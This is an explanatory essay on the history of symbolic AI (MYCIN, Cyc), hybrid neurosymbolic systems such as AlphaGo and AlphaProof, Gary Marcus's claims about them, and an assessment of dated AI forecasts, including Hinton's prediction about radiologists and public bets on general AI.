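An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, used about 450 such rules to diagnose blood infections. If a patient with weakened defences had a rod-shaped bacterium that did not hold a standard stain, one rule gave evidence of strength 0.6 that the bacterium was *Pseudomonas*. If another rule added evidence of strength 0.5, MYCIN combined the two as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. A doctor who doubted the diagnosis could ask to see the rules behind it. In tests, MYCIN matched some experts and did considerably better than junior doctors.

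The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out the configuration of each customer's machine. This had taken people up to 90 days, and XCON cut it to about 90 minutes. Other companies bought expert systems in the 1980s, hoping to capture what their own specialists knew, but the boom ended late in the decade. Specialists struggled to put their knowledge into rules, large sets of rules were hard to maintain, and the programs failed badly outside their field. For example, a medical program given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots might diagnose measles.

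### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought programs needed common sense. His doctoral project, the Automated Mathematician (1976), started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers but soon ran out of interesting things to find. Lenat came to believe that a program learns only at the edge of what it already knows, so people would have to write the first million or so rules by hand. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what his staff entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

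| Year | Rules and assertions | Effort so far | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Just begun | Two years | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years in all, probably twice that |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years | Great progress in reading and machine learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | Not given | 100 million by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows |
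| 2023 | Tens of millions | 2,000 person-years | A partnership with language models |

Lenat's upper estimate of the effort was about right, and his team wrote roughly a hundred times as many rules as his lower estimate. His forecast failed because, even with those rules, Cyc never began to learn by itself on the scale he had promised. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) did report that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the cost at $200 million for about 30 million assertions, or nearly $7 each.

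*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cyc would work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program first assumes that the person is not smiling. It then applies stored rules: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. The result contradicts the assumption, so Cyc rejects the assumption and can print the whole chain of reasoning as an explanation.

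But each of these rules has exceptions, and Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If every step had an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting an exception, an argument of that length would hold only 37 per cent of the time. LeCun's formula gives the same figure for a hundred tokens from a language model at the same error rate. Cyc weighs arguments for and against each answer, which should catch some of the exceptions, and its explicit rules make the remaining mistakes easier to trace.

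Speed was a more serious problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle derive whatever followed from its rules. But it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team switched it off around 2013. Cyc instead relies on more than 1,100 specialised modules, including ones for solving quadratic equations and balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow for a new job, the staff asked experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another module. So new abilities kept requiring human labour, and Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total. Neural networks had a great advantage here, because developers could improve them by buying more computation.

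Lenat also claimed in 1995 that statistical methods were a dead end for working out what some pronouns refer to. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions". Language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, now answer them routinely.

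Cyc was only one project, and outsiders could not examine most of it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why it had so little influence outside Cycorp, Lenat's company. Cyc did not compete on public benchmarks, and the $200 million spent on it over four decades is very little compared with what AI companies spend today. Its record is strong evidence against writing down common sense by hand but weaker evidence against symbolic AI in general. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus thought that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though he did not expect Cyc to replace language models.

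### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky proposed another alternative in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as many small agents, none intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower, an agent called Builder calls on other agents to start the tower, add blocks and finish it. The agent that adds blocks calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Agents also compete. If Builder and an agent called Wrecker keep fighting for control of the child's hands, the agent above them, which is in charge of play, weakens, and hunger or sleep may take over.

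The book says much less about how to build or train such agents, and nobody has turned it into a system with general capability. Cyc resembled Minsky's design in some ways, since the fastest module that could make progress on a problem went first and the others then had another chance. Minsky admired Cyc and called the rest of AI research brain-dead. The failure of Cyc's theorem prover fits his view that no uniform mechanism would be enough. The success of the transformer is harder to reconcile with that view, because one basic design now handles text, images and program code. But developers connect transformers to many specialised programs, such as search engines and code interpreters.

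### How three hybrid systems divide the work

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, combines neural networks with a tree search. One network gives each possible move a probability, and another estimates who will win from a given position. The symbolic part knows the exact rules of Go, tries out sequences of moves and keeps count of the results. Leaving out a constant, it next explores the move with the highest value of

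Q + P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, Q is the average result of those tries, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The table shows a position after 16 tries.

| Move | P | n | Q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The network ranked A first, but the search has found better results after B, so it explores B next. The search can therefore correct the network, although it also depends on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

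AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses the proof checker Lean. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes it as a language model feeding a search through formal proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the network might write the numbers as 2a and 2b and then rewrite their sum as 2(a + b). Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. If the network wrote 2ab instead, Lean would reject the step, and the network would have to find the right one. Lean's verdicts also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the symbolic part helps train the network.

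A language model with a code interpreter divides the work differently. Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers up to 10,000 are divisible by 7 or 11. The network writes a short program that tests every number, the interpreter runs it, and the network reports the result, 2,208. If the network had mistakenly written "and" instead of "or", the interpreter would have returned 129. The interpreter runs the program correctly but doesn't check whether it answers the question, so that depends on the network.

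### Marcus's claim of vindication

By Marcus's definition, all three systems are neurosymbolic, another word for hybrid. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls that Geoffrey Hinton mocked such systems in 2018, comparing them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus answers that OpenAI put a program inside its language models in 2023 by giving them a Python interpreter. François Chollet agrees that this combination and AlphaGo are both neurosymbolic.

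Marcus has applied the label more and more widely. In early 2025 he counted the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 as support for his view because its developers used a rule-based program to check some kinds of answers during training. A year later, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and concluded, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

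He already held this position in 2018, when he described deep learning as a power screwdriver that belonged in a toolbox with other tools. He also admits that adding an interpreter to a language model may not lead to general intelligence, because the network still has to write the code and can get it badly wrong on unfamiliar problems.

### The reply, and the problem of attribution

Defenders of neural networks reply that using a tool is different from having symbols built in. Cyc's staff wrote down what the system was supposed to know, but Python contains no facts about medicine or demonstrators. A trained network decides when to use it, writes the program and interprets the output. People use calculators in much the same way, and that isn't taken as evidence that brains have calculators built in. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that a mind needs operations on variables,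 structured representations and separate records for individuals. A network's use of Python doesn't show whether the network itself has any of these.

Belle and Marcus acknowledge part of this difficulty in a footnote. They leave open whether adding a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Marcus's definition is also very broad. Every neural network runs inside ordinary software, so if a file of if-then branches is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every commercial AI product qualifies.

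The reply works less well for AlphaGo, where people did write the search procedure and the rules of the game. But search is one of the two methods that Sutton recommended in *The Bitter Lesson* because they make good use of computation. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". AlphaGo's victories therefore don't show who is right, because its search fits both Marcus's case for symbols and Sutton's case for computation.

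### Removing one part

Engineers can test what each part of a hybrid system contributes by removing it and measuring how much performance drops. If the symbolic part does most of the reasoning, the network should do very badly without it. If it is only a convenience, the drop should be small and shrink as networks improve. Developers have published several such comparisons.

| System and test | Whole system | Symbolic part removed | Network removed |
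|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Elo rating at Go | 5,185 | 3,055 | Not reported |
| AlphaGeometry, 30 Olympiad geometry problems | 25 | Not reported | 14 |
| OpenAI's o3, AIME 2025 mathematics contest | 98.4% | 88.9% | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 38.6% | 25.4% | Not applicable |

AlphaGo Zero lost the most without search, falling by 2,130 rating points. By the Elo formula, a player that much weaker would score about five points in a million games against the full system, so search was essential to its superhuman play. But the network alone had learned a great deal about Go that nobody had written down, and it was almost as strong as the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

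AlphaGeometry is the critics' strongest example. A language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine derives the consequences. The engine solved 14 of the 30 problems without the network, and other researchers later solved 21 by combining purely symbolic methods. Geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well, because people worked out an exact language for it long ago.

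Python removed most of o3's remaining errors, but the model already solved nearly nine in ten problems without it. The contest's answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can sometimes find one by trying every possibility. Marcus relied heavily on Grok 4's results, but that model could search the web as well as run Python. Some of its 13-point gain may have come from looking up facts, which would be weak evidence that symbols improve reasoning.

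These comparisons remove the symbolic part only after training, so they can understate how much it contributed. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the moves its own search selected. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on 10 million chess games whose positions had been evaluated by Stockfish, a program that relies on search. The transformer reached grandmaster level in fast online games without using search. That success belongs partly to Stockfish if one counts the evaluations used in training. To measure the symbolic part's full contribution, developers would have to train the same network again without it, which is expensive for a leading language model.

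Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad suggest that networks can learn to work with less help. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, but people first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and the networks were newer, but the 2025 results show that a system can reach that level without writing its proofs in Lean.

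Anthropic could test Marcus's explanation of Claude Code the same way. It could run an old model in the current program and the current model in an old program, then compare the results. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test allows a rough version of this comparison. If its standard setup did not change between March and November 2026, better models account for almost all of the rise in scores. But software adapted to GPT-6.2 Astra added almost 30 points to that model's score, so the surrounding program matters too.

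### OpenAI's machine-checkable proofs

The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers OpenAI posted in October, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. For these papers, a mathematician who trusts the checker needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, not follow every step. This supports Marcus's view that symbolic tools can make a language model's work more trustworthy. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because of a sign error, which a proof checker would normally catch.

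The figure does not show how the model found the proofs. It may have used a checker at every step, as AlphaProof did, or it may have written an ordinary proof first and translated it afterwards. In the second case, the checker confirmed the proof but did not help the model find it, unless it had also provided rewards during training. For the same reason, the remaining 55 per cent do not show that the model works well without symbols. Some of those papers may lack code only because nobody has yet formalised the definitions they need. A useful experiment would give the same model the same problems with and without access to Lean, and have mathematicians count the correct proofs without knowing which ones were produced with Lean.

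### Could a cheaper hybrid replace language models?

In June 2026 Marcus predicted that a cheaper neurosymbolic AI would displace language models. He had made a similar forecast in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), where he wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". More than two years after that article, the strongest general-purpose systems are still built around language models.

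Some evidence suggests that hybrids can use less energy. In early 2026 researchers at Tufts University tested simulated robots on a small Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their hybrid, which plans with symbols and uses learned skills to move the blocks, succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best purely neural system. Training it took about a hundredth of the energy. But the puzzle has a few exact rules, which makes it ideal for a symbolic planner, whereas a language model's customers may want help with tasks as different as summarising a contract and repairing a spreadsheet.

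The prediction also depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. If a small language model that makes heavy use of tools replaces a large one, Marcus could call it a neurosymbolic victory and his opponents a better language model. Marcus wrote in a 2025 essay that leaving language models at the core of future systems "may be a mistake", which suggests a stricter standard. To meet it, a system with something else at its core would have to match the best language models on a broad test such as the Remote Labor Index, at a lower cost per project.

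## How the dated predictions of both sides turned out

Marcus's forecast that a cheaper hybrid will displace language models has no deadline, so nobody can call it wrong yet. Other forecasts in the dispute had deadlines, many of which have passed.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, one needs to know who made it, when, exactly what they claimed, the deadline and the threshold for success. An event, such as the release of GPT-4, can serve as the deadline. Each forecast then gets one of four verdicts, here as of early December 2026:

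- Right, if the whole claim came true by the deadline.
- Wrong, if it did not, even if it came close or came true later.
- Not yet due, if the deadline is still ahead. A claim that something will never happen stays here until a counterexample makes it wrong.
- Too vague to score, if two fair readings of the original words give opposite verdicts.

Only the original words count. A forecaster's later explanation may show why the forecast failed, but it can't change the verdict.

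In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do", a statement quoted in the slides for Melanie Mitchell's talk *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He was wrong, because in 1985 there were still thousands of jobs that no machine could do, and even one would have been enough to disprove a claim about "any work".

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that "Human-level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". By late 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but evaluators still rejected more than half of the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 attempted. Legg was right if "human-level" means matching people at some of their hardest mental work, but wrong if it means matching them at nearly everything. His prediction is therefore too vague to score, although it came much closer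 than Simon's.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. Those deadlines fall in late 2021 and late 2026.

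The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Sutton and Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn to see, but whether hospitals would need fewer doctors also depended on medicine, law and economics.

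Neural networks soon beat doctors at narrow tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such systems look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. The five-year forecast was wrong because spotting pneumonia is only a small part of reading scans.

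The ten-year forecast did better. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five leading general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83 per cent right and the best model about 30 per cent. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for trainee radiologists, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

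A 2026 version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, also recorded the confidence of each answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy. But when points were deducted for confident mistakes, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. In a simplified version of this scoring, each correct answer given with full confidence earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A model that answers all 200 cases and gets 120 right then scores 40, while a model that answers only 100 and gets 90 right scores 80, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

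The best evidence for Hinton's prediction came from a specialised network, two months before his second deadline. RADAR, developed by Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several hospitals, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs and other structures. *RADAR* explains that the network learned from more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors had written about them, so nobody had to mark the diseased areas by hand. In a test on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior, according to The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

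Tests like this can mislead. Mousa recalls that software for reading mammograms did well in trials in the 1990s, but at the clinics that adopted it, doctors performed 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Newer systems have done better with real patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But radiologists still took part, so the trial did not test whether AI is better alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that there is not yet evidence that AI could replace radiologists.

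Hinton's ten-year forecast is too vague to score because he did not say which scans or which radiologists he meant. A network now does better than most radiologists in a test on abdominal CT, but general-purpose models still do worse than radiologists on difficult cases of mixed kinds. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took him to mean that radiologists would be completely replaceable by November 2026, apart from legal requirements, and that has not happened.

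The advice is easier to judge. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent in ten years and that employers can't find enough of them. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 per cent to 400 doctors. According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), one of them helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

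A tool can save that much time without reducing the number of jobs, because radiologists do more than read scans and because faster reading leads to more scans. A 2012 study that Mousa cites followed radiologists at three hospitals and found they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. The table shows how many radiologists a hospital would need if the number of scans rose by 25 per cent and the other work grew in proportion. RADAR's developers measured the 30.7 per cent saving in reading time when radiologists worked with the model.

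| Share of time spent reading | AI cuts reading time by 30.7% | AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 11% more radiologists | 20% fewer |
| 90% | 10% fewer | 88% fewer |

In June 2026, Hinton said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* that his idea of the job came from a former student who did not particularly like people and only interpreted scans. He also admitted that he had not expected cheaper readings to increase the number of scans. His idea of the job may fit some radiologists well, since a reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and do little except read scans.

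Law and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs, even against a network more accurate than every radiologist. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some malpractice policies don't cover diagnoses made by software alone.

Commentators have often judged the forecast by employment alone. Marcus wrote in 2022 that "not a single radiologist has been replaced", and in *Two years later* he marked this "Still true". But Hinton had predicted better readings, which are possible without any job losses. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, add that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. Technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images, so this shortage shows that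 demand for scans is high but is not evidence of who reads them best.

### Sixteen predictions

The table has eight predictions of progress and eight predictions of a limit, a slowdown or the success of a rival method.

| Who and when | Expected | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Progress | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Larry Jackel, 1995 | Progress | A theory explains why big networks trained with backpropagation work | 2000 | Wrong |
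| Vladimir Vapnik, 1995 | Limit | Nobody uses such networks any more | 2005 | Wrong |
| Douglas Lenat, 2001 | Rival method | Cyc contains 100 million rules and assertions | 2007 | Wrong |
| Legg, 2008 | Progress | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s | Too vague |
| Hinton, 2016 | Progress | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong |
| Stuart Russell, 2019 | Progress | Superintelligent AI arrives | About 2099 | Not yet due |
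| Jared Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Progress | Loss follows the measured formula in much larger models | The next such model, GPT-3 | Right |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Limit | No language model learns from text that an object moves with the table under it | Never | Wrong |
| Scott Alexander, June 2022 | Progress | An image generator gets three of five complicated scenes right | June 2025 | Right |
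| Marcus, December 2022 | Limit | GPT-4 still invents facts and makes foolish errors | GPT-4's release | Right |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | Progress | AI is smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Obsolete, June 2024 | Slowdown | The next generation improves much less than GPT-4 did | The next generation | Too vague |
| Marcus, August 2024 | Slowdown | The generative AI bubble collapses | Within weeks | Wrong |
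| Marcus, December 2024 | Limit | AI can do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Limit | Time horizons level off below about 4.5 hours | None; GPT-6 Astra passed the ceiling | Wrong |

About three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus predicted that it would still invent facts and make reasoning errors. He was clearly right, since OpenAI's own technical report listed both among the model's weaknesses. But the forecast was fairly safe, because no earlier language model had come close to removing these faults.

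The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist, predicted that the next generation of models would improve less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because good training data was running out. This was right if the next generation was GPT-4.5, but probably wrong if it was GPT-5, because METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. The journalist had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that reinforcement learning "may totally work".

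Ge and colleagues offered their S-curve only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, so their error is less serious than a failed firm prediction. Russell expected superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, probably within his children's lifetime. He described his timeline of about eighty years as more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. People who heard him in 2019 are unlikely to live long enough to see the forecast proved wrong if it fails.

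### Bets with named tasks

Both sides of a bet have to agree on a threshold in advance. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader named Vitor that image generators would be able to combine familiar things correctly by June 2025. At the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but it often failed when asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if a generator got at least three of five such scenes right, with ten attempts at each.

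Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen was not allowed to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Critics also disputed whether the details of the pictures were correct, which the bet's written prompts did not settle. Alexander withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the conditions in time.

Alexander had made the bet to support his view that larger models would stop making such mistakes. The outcome is good evidence that neural networks can recombine parts of a scene, but because GPT-4o produces images by a different method from DALL-E 2, it is weaker evidence that size alone was enough.

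In 2022, Elon Musk said he would be surprised if general AI had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. With Ernest Davis, Marcus proposed five tasks: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. He did not take the bet. In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet $1 million against that. Musk did not take this bet either, and would have lost if he had.

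Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for general AI, accepted a bet with Marcus in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. He may not have been that confident, since people also make public bets to clarify their views.

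The list keeps four of the five tasks that Marcus offered Musk and drops the cooking. It adds writing brief biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning a new video game within hours. The last three tasks are much harder: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. AI may fail only two of the ten, so it has to manage at least one of these three even if it does everything else.

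Recent results favour Brundage on some of the tasks, though the bet has another year to run. Language models have written very long computer-checked proofs, and two of them did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Judges would have to decide whether the Riemann proof counts as a great discovery, since Levent Alpöge guided that work for months and a mathematical proof may not be a scientific discovery.

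### Marcus's predictions about money

Marcus has repeatedly predicted a financial collapse without always defining what would count as one. He set his clearest deadline in August 2024, when he wrote that the generative AI bubble would end within days or weeks, rather than in 2025 as an earlier essay of his had predicted. Two months later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

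A year later, Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, described the backlash against AI as a vindication of Marcus. Sam Altman had just used the word "bubble", and an MIT survey had reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. These were signs of disappointment, but investment had not collapsed. In November 2026 Marcus was still complaining about the size of the investment, but in *The great Generative AI unraveling* he sets no date by which it must have paid off.

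In another post, Marcus accepts that AI could someday be worth a trillion dollars a year, but says this will require a different, more reliable kind of AI. Scoring this prediction would require a definition of "different", and the two sides already disagree about what counts as a hybrid.

A technical slowdown in AI need not cause a financial crash. In June 2024 the Obsolete Newsletter predicted that if deep learning hit a wall, investment would collapse, sceptics would celebrate and governments would lose interest in regulation. Gains from pretraining did slow later that year and the sceptics celebrated, but OpenAI's o1 showed investors another way to improve models. A financial forecast therefore needs its own threshold, such as the combined yearly data-centre spending of five named companies falling by half before the end of 2028.

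### Surveys and arrival dates

Surveys of experts are a useful check on famous forecasters, but the results depend heavily on who is asked and how. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people as part of a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of them worked in universities. Seventy-six per cent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general AI.

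This survey result is good evidence that many researchers rejected the strong scaling hypothesis. But the question had no deadline, so the answers don't show whether those researchers expected general AI soon by some other route. The question also didn't define "current approaches", so one respondent might have meant pretraining alone while another included the reinforcement learning behind o1. Academics usually have less computing power than companies, which could make them more interested in other ideas or less dependent on the success of scaling.

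In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the previous year's survey, that date was 2060. But when the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer. The exact years deserve little trust because the 69-year gap came largely from wording, but the 13-year shift in the answer to the same question probably reflects a real change of mind after ChatGPT.

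Some people changed their minds again in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. His forecast therefore assumes that progress in mathematics, where programs can check the answers, will extend to other fields, which critics such as Marcus doubt.

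The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil said full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after. But he also saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 20 per cent was right or wrong. The Brier score measures such forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

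| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The score, averaged over many forecasts, shows which forecasters put high probabilities on things that happen. But it needs many events, and general AI can arrive only once. Forecasters who want a track record before then also have to predict smaller things, such as next year's time horizons.

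### How forecasters went wrong

People who predicted limits often mistook the weaknesses of one system for the weaknesses of the whole approach. Vapnik judged large networks when computers were too slow and datasets too small to train them well, and LeCun judged what models could learn from text by the language models of early 2022. Gans made a similar mistake when he criticised Hinton and wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing a scan without being told what to look for. RADAR checks for 146 conditions at once, though it does not cover every kind of scan.

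Optimists tended to mistake success at one task for the ability to do a whole job. Hinton had seen networks classify images and concluded that hospitals would need fewer doctors. Simon had seen programs solve puzzles and prove theorems, and predicted that machines would be able to do "any work" a man can do. Such a prediction also fails if machines can do 95 per cent of jobs but not the hardest ones.

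Forecasters who miss a deadline often reply that they had the direction right. Hinton said this in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, and in 2026 he still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He may be right, but his new forecast has no deadline, and the deadline in the old one mattered to anyone who acted on it. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The same standard applies to critics, so a crash in 2028 would not make Marcus's forecast of a collapse within weeks correct.

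Some forecasters also changed the threshold afterwards. Alexander replaced the people in the bet with robots, and Marcus later judged his 2022 essay by its narrowest claim. Such changes are not always self-serving. In 2026, Hinton recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer read scans in about five years. He had predicted only that deep learning would read them better, so his version makes his error look worse.

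Forecasts of general AI have often been too early, but recent forecasts based on measured trends have often been too late. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about five times as long as METR's original trend implied, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved about nine years earlier than forecasters expected. The trend-based forecasts may have been late partly because they were based on a constant pace, and the pace increased. The date of general AI, however, depends on whichever ability takes longest to develop, so progress in mathematics or programming does little to bring it forward if judgement or physical skill lags behind.

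### What famous quotations leave out

The sixteen predictions in the table can't show which side forecasts better. Well-known forecasts are easier to find, and a forecast often becomes well known because it failed. Suppose optimists made 100 forecasts and half came true. If later writers quoted a fifth of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, readers would see ten failures and one success, and would think the optimists were wrong 91 per cent of the time instead of 50.

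Mitchell's slides, for example, quote Simon, Legg, Musk and several other optimists, but no critic whose prediction of a limit failed. This suited a talk about why AI is hard. Someone with the opposite aim could make AI look easy by quoting Vapnik, Lenat and LeCun. The slides also include Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 statement that Facebook wanted to surpass human vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. He called this a goal, so it isn't a failed forecast.

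A complete list of forecasts is fairer than a selection of well-known ones because it includes forgotten failures and successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes forecasts for the following year and then grades them. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial hit counts as half.

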